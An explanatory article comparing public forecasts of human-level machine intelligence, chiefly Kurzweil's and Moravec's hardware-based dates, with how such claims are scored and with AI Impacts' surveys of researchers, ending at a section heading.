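# Public Predictions About Machine Intelligence and How They Compare with Researchers' Assessments

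## The claims, the people who make them and how a claim is scored

Public predictions about machine intelligence are claims, made to a general audience, about when machines will match or outdo human minds and when people will merge with them. They appear in books, talks, interviews, posts and news stories, and futurists, well-known scientists and company leaders have been making them since the 1950s. People who work on the technology produce technical assessments, which are estimates made by surveying researchers, reviewing evidence, measuring trends or running forecasting panels. Both predictions and assessments usually come down to a year, which means very little unless the reader knows what is supposed to happen in that year and how sure the forecaster was.

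### A brain for a thousand dollars

A prediction in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) shows how hard it can be to score a claim, even after its date has passed. Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed a reading machine for blind people and commercial speech recognition systems, wrote part of the book as a tour of future years. In his summary of 2019, a $1,000 computing device roughly equals the human brain in computational ability.

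Kurzweil gives the computer's price as $1,000 in the list of contents but $4,000, in 1999 dollars, in the chapter itself. In 1999 he put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second (2 × 10¹⁶). By 2005, in a Forbes interview excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he gave half that figure. Anyone scoring the claim therefore has to choose between two prices and two estimates of the brain's capacity.

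Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain vary widely. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy. His main method was to count the signals passing between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), and he assumed that each cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arriving at synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal and got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10²¹.

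Carlsmith cited a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ operations per second. If price scales with power, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations per second. That is 1/2,000 of Kurzweil's 1999 estimate for the brain, 1/100 of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and just enough for the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A $4,000 budget reduces the shortfall against Kurzweil's estimate to a factor of 500, and adjusting for inflation would reduce it somewhat further. By his own numbers, Kurzweil therefore missed by a factor of at least several hundred. His prediction counts as correct only if the brain needs far less computing power than he estimated.

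Even the word "calculation" can be read in more than one way. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that a tenfold fall in the price of arithmetic on graphics chips took about 17 years for one common type of operation and about 5 years for another. Carlsmith also doubts that "equivalent to the brain" has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. He tried to answer a different question, which is like asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job.

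Kurzweil was making a claim about hardware, not intelligence, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he acknowledged that whether the software would exist was more controversial. Readers did not always distinguish the two. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999) fairly described his prediction as a $1,000 computer matching the brain's "processing power", but Kirkus Reviews' *The Age of Spiritual Machines* said he expected machines with as much memory "and intelligence as ourselves" in another 20 years or so. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in an online list of failed AI predictions, marks him wrong for writing that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. But in his chapter on 2019, he wrote that by general agreement no computer had yet passed a valid one.

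### What is supposed to happen

The Turing test is the oldest of the usual targets. A machine passes if judges conversing by text cannot reliably tell it from a person. The difficulty depends on who the judges are and how long they have. Kurzweil anticipated this. He predicted that in 2019 there would be many reports of computers passing, but that informed observers would reject them because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short.

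Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Machines may be able to do most of this work many years before they can do all of it, and speakers differ over which they mean, so a predicted date for AGI is useful only if it comes with a clear definition.

Researchers who run surveys have tried to define their terms more strictly. They use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical work such as plumbing. A related term, "full automation of labour", refers to the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. Many people might still have jobs at that point, because the term describes what is feasible rather than what employers have adopted.

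Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. It might follow AGI within months or take decades, so predicted dates for the two are separate claims. The singularity is a predicted period of technological change too fast for anyone to foresee its results. Kurzweil dates it to 2045 and ties it to people merging with machines.

Merging is the most loosely defined target. Its most modest form is a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Its most extreme form is whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, which is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicts high-bandwidth connections to the brain by 2029, but he does not expect the clear distinction between humans and computers to disappear until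 2099. The German trade paper Computerwoche published a later timeline of his forecasts, in which people can no longer tell their biology from their technology in 2045.

The same timeline lists $1,000 hardware performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, computers simulating an entire brain in 2025, and machine intelligence matching the range and subtlety of human intelligence in 2030. A journalist who wants "Kurzweil's date" can accurately quote any of four. If a machine passes a demanding Turing test in 2029 while people remain better and cheaper at nursing, roofing and running a restaurant, the 2029 date will be right for the Turing test but wrong for HLMI.

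### Who is speaking

Futurists make long-range forecasts for a living. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn co-founded, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Scientists famous in other fields, such as cosmology, bring a large audience and a reputation earned on different questions. Company leaders know what their laboratories are building, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade.

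Most AI researchers work on particular problems such as vision, language or robot movement. Far fewer work on AGI, and those who do have chosen a career that makes more sense if AGI is achievable. Sceptics come from several professions, including philosophy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Kurzweil's forecasts alongside two philosophers' arguments: Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and John Searle's Chinese room. Searle's thought experiment is meant to show that a computer could handle language without understanding any of it.

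One person can belong to several of these groups. Kurzweil is a futurist who has also built working pattern-recognition systems and founded companies to sell them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is a researcher, an entrepreneur and a prominent sceptic. Dario Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when he suggested some of the arguments that led to Carlsmith's report, and he now runs Anthropic, an AI company. Any claim that "experts" expect one thing and "company leaders" another depends on how people like these are classified.

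Technical assessments come in four main kinds:

- In a survey, many researchers give dates or probabilities in answer to the same questions.
- In a review panel, a group of specialists reads the evidence and agrees on a joint judgement.
- A measured trend is a series of observations, such as AI Impacts' chip prices, which somebody may or may not extend into the future.
- In a scored forecasting panel, people put probabilities on questions with closing dates, and the organisers grade them once the answers are in. Some panels recruit superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on such questions.

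Carlsmith's report does not fit neatly anywhere. It is closest to a review, but the judgement is one man's.

### Can anyone tell whether it came true?

A prediction is resolvable if its wording and date let independent people agree on whether it came true. Many confident statements fail this test. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie quoted a line from a 2005 talk by Kurzweil: "By 2010 computers will disappear." This was false if taken literally, and if it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true when he said it, since people in his audience could have been carrying a BlackBerry or a Treo.

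Kurzweil has also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029, a prediction that is much easier to hold him to. Both sides of a bet have a reason to agree on the terms beforehand. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050, and promised to score them himself every year (Brooks 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*).

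Some claims have no date because they are conditional. One example from Armstrong and Sotala's classification of AI predictions is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap and easy to copy. No one can judge whether that is right until somebody builds such an AI. They also class plans as conditional, such as the claim that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI, because a plan predicts what would happen if someone tried it.

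### Marking from true to false

The usual way to score a prediction written in ordinary prose is to ask several people whether it came true. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. The middle grades allow for predictions that are right in substance but wrong in extent, though they also leave much to the rater's judgment. One group of volunteers rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true, while another group using the same scale rated 30% that way.

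Five-point scales differ in what they measure. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts grade Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations as "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had materialised), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?". This scale mixes accuracy with how impressive the prediction was, and has a separate grade for things that might still happen. About 45% of the predictions counted as accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so it is hard to know whether 45% is good. He also noticed that the experts agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

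### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster states a probability, the Brier score is a better tool. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.1² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

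Because the score squares the error, a forecaster expects to do best by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Kahn and Wiener's list shows what the score adds to a percentage. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on it, and Muehlhauser concludes from this and from the odds they put on a second, "less likely" list that they did expect about that share to come true. Put 90% on each of 100 items, let 45 come true, and the Brier score is 0.45. A reader who knew nothing and wrote 50% beside every item would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a gentler reading, on which "great likelihood" might mean as little as 65%, and even that gives about 0.29. (These figures take the experts' 45%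 at face value, which for the vaguer items is generous to everyone involved.)

A Brier score can't be calculated from a date without a probability. Someone who predicts "human-level AI by 2029" might be 51% sure or 99% sure. If 2029 passes without it, the first person scores 0.26 and the second 0.98. Treating every bare date as a 100% forecast would be harsh on people who offered a best guess. Comparing two forecasters' scores is also only sound if they answered the same questions, because anyone can score close to zero by predicting something as easy as a sunrise.

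### What a percentage correct can hide

Most public predictions come without probabilities, so they can only be scored by the share that came true, which is easy to distort. Obvious predictions raise that share, and so do vague ones, because a charitable rater can usually find a reading that fits. Kurzweil defended his forecast of eyeglasses with built-in displays by telling a critic that he had said only that such displays would exist, not that they would be common. He used defences of this kind to count 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct.

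Linked claims are a subtler problem. One reader who replied to Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster can state Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as one prediction or as separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and the speed of certain programs. Separate predictions would count a single insight or mistake several times. Another commenter, who had volunteered to mark the predictions, cited Kurzweil's forecast that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% even though the intelligent roads he predicted were not in use.

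## How futurists derive dates from growth curves

Kurzweil estimated how many calculations the brain performs each second, then projected the falling price of computing to find when $1,000 would buy a computer that fast. He expected software with human-level intelligence to follow about a decade later. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been making similar calculations since the 1970s.

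Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also gave the steady progress of computer hardware as his main reason for expecting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

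### Estimating the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which biologists understand unusually well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 100 × 1 million × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

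Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

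His estimate had grown over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled starting in the 1970s with 10¹² operations per second, which he got by comparing switching in the brain and in computer circuits. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold to 10¹⁴.

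Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this figure conservatively high and acknowledged that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave separate figures for two targets. A computer that reproduces what each brain region does would need 10¹⁶, and one that simulates the important details of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹.

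| Estimate | Calculations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | Switching operations |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Connections × 200 per second |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁹ | Reproducing functions, or simulating details |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Signals between nerve cells |

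Much of the disagreement is about what the computer has to do. Moravec assumed very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of thousands of neurons. His estimate was about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he accepted was probably too low to simulate an actual one. Uploading a particular person's mind requires a number from further down the table than building a machine that can do the same jobs.

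Some specialists thought even the high estimates were too low. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the hardware could be short of the brain's power by a factor of up to 10¹⁰.

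### The law of accelerating returns

Predicting a date also requires a growth rate, and Kurzweil took his from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage produces better tools for creating the next. He adds that success attracts more money, which makes the growth rate itself grow. When one technology reaches its limits, he expects another to take over.

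Ray Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. From 1910 to 1950, the computing speed that $1,000 could buy took three years to double. Over the next 16 years the doubling time was two years, and by 2001, he wrote, it was down to one. The growth had continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law described.

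Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If $1,000 buys *P*₀ calculations per second today and the doubling time is *D* years, then after *t* years it buys

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Kurzweil derived exponential growth in computing power from two assumptions. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because people use computers to design computers. Together these assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, where *c* is a constant, so *W* and *V* both grow exponentially.

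He then added spending on computing, which grows exponentially too, at some rate *k*. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *c* e^(*kt*) *W*, and its solution is

*W*(*t*) = *W*₀ × exp[(*c*/*k*)(e^(*kt*) − 1)]

This is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (In his 2001 essay Kurzweil made a slip here. His simplified formula has *t*² in the exponent, so its growth rate rises only in a straight line. The 2005 derivation has the right form.)

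The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives about 1.4 × 10⁹ for 1999 and 5.5 × 10¹⁴ for 2019, an increase of about 390,000 times. If growth had stayed at the curve's 1999 rate, a doubling about every 15 months, the increase would have been about 85,000 times. The double exponential is therefore higher by a factor of about 4.5 after 20 years and nearly 50,000 after 50. For a forecast of two decades, getting the ordinary doubling time right matters much more than including the double exponential. Doubling every year for 20 years multiplies computing power by about a million, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about a thousand.

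### Working the 1999 forecast through

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil assumed the simpler kind of growth, with a doubling every 12 months. He started with $2,000 worth of specialised neural-network chips, which in 1997 could perform about 2 billion calculations per second. After 23 doublings, in 2020, the figure is 2 × 10⁹ × 2²³, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, which he rounded to the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶.

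This arithmetic probably explains why the book gives two prices for the 2019 computer. One year earlier there would have been only 22 doublings, so matching the brain would have cost twice as much, or $4,000, which is the price in the 2019 chapter. On the same figures, a $1,000 machine would not have matched the brain until 2021. He gave 2025 for an ordinary personal computer, which is less efficient at this type of calculation.

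For $1,000 to buy computing power equal to the brain's in 2019, the amount it bought would have had to grow about 14 million times from the fitted curve's 1.4 × 10⁹ in 1999. That is just under 24 doublings in 20 years, or one every ten months. Starting from the neural-network chips instead gives a doubling every eleven months.

The graphics chip that Carlsmith cited delivered about 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000. That is about 7,000 times the 1999 figure, or one doubling every 19 months. The comparison is rough and, if anything, overstates the growth, because it sets a graphics chip against the general-purpose computers on Kurzweil's chart. Doubling every 19 months is still very fast compared with almost any other industry, but over 20 years the difference between 19 months and 10 accounts for the 2,000-fold shortfall.

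How much computing $1,000 buys today depends on what the buyer wants to compute. AI Impacts found two rates of price decline, tenfold in about 17 years and tenfold in about 5. If those rates held after 2019, $1,000 would buy between 2.6 × 10¹³ and 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2026. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for the same year, roughly 400 to 4,000 times as much. At the faster rate, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2036, and at the slower rate in about 2075.

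Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up better. In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and Carlsmith's $10,000 chip could perform up to ten times that many. In 1998 Moravec forecast 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 by about 2030. If the AI Impacts rates held, hardware would reach that level around 2024 or 2036, depending on the rate. Moravec expected slower hardware progress than Kurzweil did, and he also estimated that matching a human brain would take much less computing power.

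### What happens if the brain estimate is wrong

A forecaster can rearrange the exponential formula to get the date directly. If *B* is the brain's computing power, $1,000 will buy it after

*t* = *D* × log₂(*B*/*P*₀) years

The date depends on the logarithm of *B*, so even a large error in the brain estimate moves it by relatively few years. A factor of 100 is only 6.6 doublings. Kurzweil relied on this when he wrote that estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years, and he counted a factor of 100 as about six years at the pace of 2001. But *D* multiplies the whole expression, so if prices fall more slowly, the target date moves later and every error in the brain estimate shifts it by more years.

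The table starts from 1.4 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 1999 and varies both numbers.

| Doubling time | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁴ | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁶ | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 19 months | 2026 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2047 | 2060 |

Being wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years with yearly doubling, and by more than thirteen with doubling every two years. The dates in the table span 44 years, although none of the assumptions would have looked absurd in 1999. Giving a single year without a range therefore misleads the public about how precise the method is.

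Kurzweil's dates changed slightly over time. He gave around 2020 in 1999, "around the year 2023" in the 2001 essay, and 2020 again in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). The 2001 essay also has personal computers reaching that level around 2020. He acknowledged that he might be off by "a year or two".

### Why prices fell more slowly

The usual objection to extending an exponential curve is that growth runs out of resources. Rabbits entering a new habitat multiply until they run short of food and space, so their numbers follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. Kurzweil agrees that every individual technology follows an S-curve, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. He claims that a new technology takes over each time, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

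Moravec had a good historical argument for the same view. In the mid-1970s, he recalled, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were close to their limits. The smallest details were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them, and the engineers also foresaw trouble with heat, wiring and stray atoms. Manufacturers solved these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. Moravec saw no reason to believe similar articles that appeared in 1996.

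Transistors kept shrinking after 1996, but Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Under this rule, transistors need less power as they shrink, so the power used by each square millimetre of chip stays constant. While the rule held, designers could fit in more transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. After it broke down, chips still gained transistors, but designers could no longer raise the speed of all of them as before. Many semiconductor engineers had already foreseen this when Kurzweil was fitting his curve. He fitted the overall trend in price and speed, and such a curve does not account for a particular physical rule that is about to stop working.

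The new technology Kurzweil expected was also late. He predicted that by 2019, three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes (tiny tubes of carbon) would be a common form of computing circuitry. Graphics chips in 2019 were still made of silicon, so they were a better design within the fifth technology rather than an example of the sixth. They gained much of their speed by doing many calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks well. Kurzweil had correctly predicted that a much larger share of computation would be massively parallel work of this kind.

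A trend like Moore's law may also not be a law of progress. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, note that the semiconductor industry officially adopted Moore's law for its planning roadmap. Companies that expect their rivals to double every two years will spend what it takes to keep up. Around the time of Kurzweil's essay, they were racing to beat the roadmap, which made growth look faster than exponential for a while. If Isaac was right, the curve reflects how much the industry was willing to invest, and the next technology may not attract the same effort on time.

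Kurzweil also tended to round in his own favour, and in an exponential forecast even a small change to the growth rate can shift the predicted date by years. He described computing power as doubling every year, but his fitted curve implies a doubling time of about 15 months in 1999. A constant 15 months would have moved the $1,000 date from 2023 to about 2028. He also wrote that the pace of progress was doubling every decade, so the world would see a century's worth in 25 years. A steady doubling each decade gives about 67 years' worth in that time, though he believed the acceleration was itself accelerating, which might explain part of the difference. In the same essay he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, when the American figure was closer to 0.2 years, and concluded that within a decade the gain would exceed a year every year.

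### From hardware to intelligence

To get from a hardware date to a date for machine intelligence, a forecaster must also assume that intelligence will follow from computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from his book, Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He was arguing against his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's evidence came from robotics. The computers available to researchers were stuck at about a million instructions per second for decades. In the 1990s they reached 100 million, and robots began to do things that had been out of reach, such as driving long distances at speed.

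In comments collected by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec what exactly was supposed to set the pace of progress. If progress depends on the computer an average researcher has, Hanson wrote, a field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. As this deliberately silly example shows, Moravec's evidence can establish that weak computers hold research back without establishing that powerful ones are enough for progress.

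Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to appear as soon as the hardware did. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after his date for the hardware. Kurzweil called adequate hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and Vinge thought that the trial and error involved in writing the software would probably require computers substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil's 1999 book claimed that the unused capacity of all the computers on the internet already exceeded that of a human brain. If so, the hardware existed at a time when nobody knew how to write the software.

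Kurzweil favoured the brain as the source for the software. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region processes information and copy the methods. He applied the same growth formulas to knowledge of human intelligence as to computers. According to John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that no one had more than a faint idea how to do this, and Kurzweil responded by pointing to the acceleration of technology.

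He answered more fully in Scientific American that the brain contains a lot of repetition, so researchers would not have to trace every connection to understand how a region works. He also pointed to the Human Genome Project. At the speeds possible when biologists first proposed it, reading the genome would have taken thousands of years, but they finished in 2003.

Genome sequencing is a weak precedent for predicting when researchers will understand the brain. Sequencing is a single task that laboratories learned to do faster, and anyone can measure progress by counting how much DNA they have read. Progress in understanding a brain has no such unit, and the early parts may well be the easy ones.

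The mathematics shows how much depends on this. Kurzweil assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge people already have, and he called the assumption conservative because good ideas multiply one another's effects. Suppose instead that growth is proportional to *W*^*a*:

d*W*/d*t* = *cW*^*a*

With *a* = 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. If *a* is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, a case that Kurzweil worked through and found hard to believe. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, *a* may be less than 1. With *a* = ½, knowledge grows only as the square of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the forecast of a singularity fails.

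No one has measured *a* for knowledge of the brain. Vinge was much more willing than Kurzweil to describe how he might be wrong, and he sketched a world in which the effect dominates. In it, engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware performance starts to level off in the early 2000s, and people have very powerful machines that never "wake up".

### What the method got right

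Extending a trend is a respectable way to forecast, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as the most widely used statistical technique in the field. In their best example, from the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

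Moravec and Kurzweil were also right that computing power would matter enormously, contrary to much of the AI research of their time. After 2012, researchers made rapid progress by training neural networks with far more computation than before. Moravec had described much of this approach in 1998. He expected very large computers to learn from large collections of examples under human supervision, and their makers to then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Kurzweil treated brain scanning as the most compelling route to intelligent software, but he also expected people to train neural networks on the world's written documents, which is much closer to how companies build today's leading systems.

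Their choice of a $1,000 machine was a poor guide to timing. Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply, so he expected AI research to wait until the hardware became affordable. But the economics he himself described for copying robot software weaken this argument, because a company that can copy a trained system millions of times has good reason to spend far more than $20 million on training it once.

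Later researchers therefore tracked different quantities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the computation used to train landmark AI systems, and 2020 work by Hernandez and Tom Brown on how much computation newer algorithms need to match a past result. The useful computation behind a system depends on the price of hardware, the size of the budget and the efficiency of the algorithms. If the price of hardware halves, the budget triples and the algorithms need a quarter of the computation, useful computation grows by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. Kurzweil's $1,000 line tracks only the price of hardware, so it can fall far behind his forecast while AI advances quickly.

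Unlike these measures, the chess ratings that Russell and Norvig used put a program and a world champion on the same numerical scale, so anyone can see where their lines cross. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no such metric exists for progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

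## How researchers estimate when machines will match people

Most of the dates researchers give for high-level machine intelligence come from polls. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie published an early poll in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computing to show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and the most common answer was "more than 50 years".

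Later pollsters often surveyed conference attendees. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe several of these polls in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In 2006, the audience at AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled attendees at a conference on AGI, who predicted much earlier dates, giving even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. People who think AGI is impossible rarely go to conferences about it, so the choice of conference probably explains much of the difference.

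Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people at an AGI conference and some of the most-cited authors in AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The survey defined this as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The surveys that followed covered every task, so their dates should be later even if researchers' opinions had not changed.

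### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly identical questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in the group's *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach from a fixed list of publication venues. Nobody has to judge who counts as an expert, and respondents cannot pass the survey on to like-minded friends.

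For the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 authors from six venues. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

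The table gives the year in which each survey's combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2016 paper gives full automation as 120 years away in its abstract and 122 in its main text. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, then moved it to 2060 after cleaning the data. In 2024 it received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake.)

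The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers expected most of these tasks to be less than ten years away, so the dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that the date for all tasks moved so much when the dates for individual tasks hardly changed.

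Between 2016 and 2023, researchers became more confident that HLMI would arrive by mid-century, but the date by which they gave it a 10% chance moved later. In 2016 they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, or by 2025. In 2023 they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2027.

When only 10% or 15% of people respond to a survey, those with strong views may be overrepresented. To reduce this risk, Grace's team keeps the invitation vague (in 2023 the topic was "the future of AI progress"), pays respondents $50 and sends repeated reminders. In 2016 the team also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents and non-respondents could still differ in opinion, though Grace makes a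 good case that the difference is not large.

Some of the known gaps in who responded would make the HLMI date too late. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The divide was far larger in 2016, when the 50% date was 30 years away for respondents educated in Asia and 74 for those educated in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference, though one would expect the most experienced researchers to differ from the newest in some consistent direction if expertise in AI research made people better at predicting when HLMI will arrive.

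The 2024 survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The responses were about 21 months old when the results came out. The 2042 date is the most recent in the series, but it reflects what published researchers thought at the end of 2024.

### From three answers to a curve

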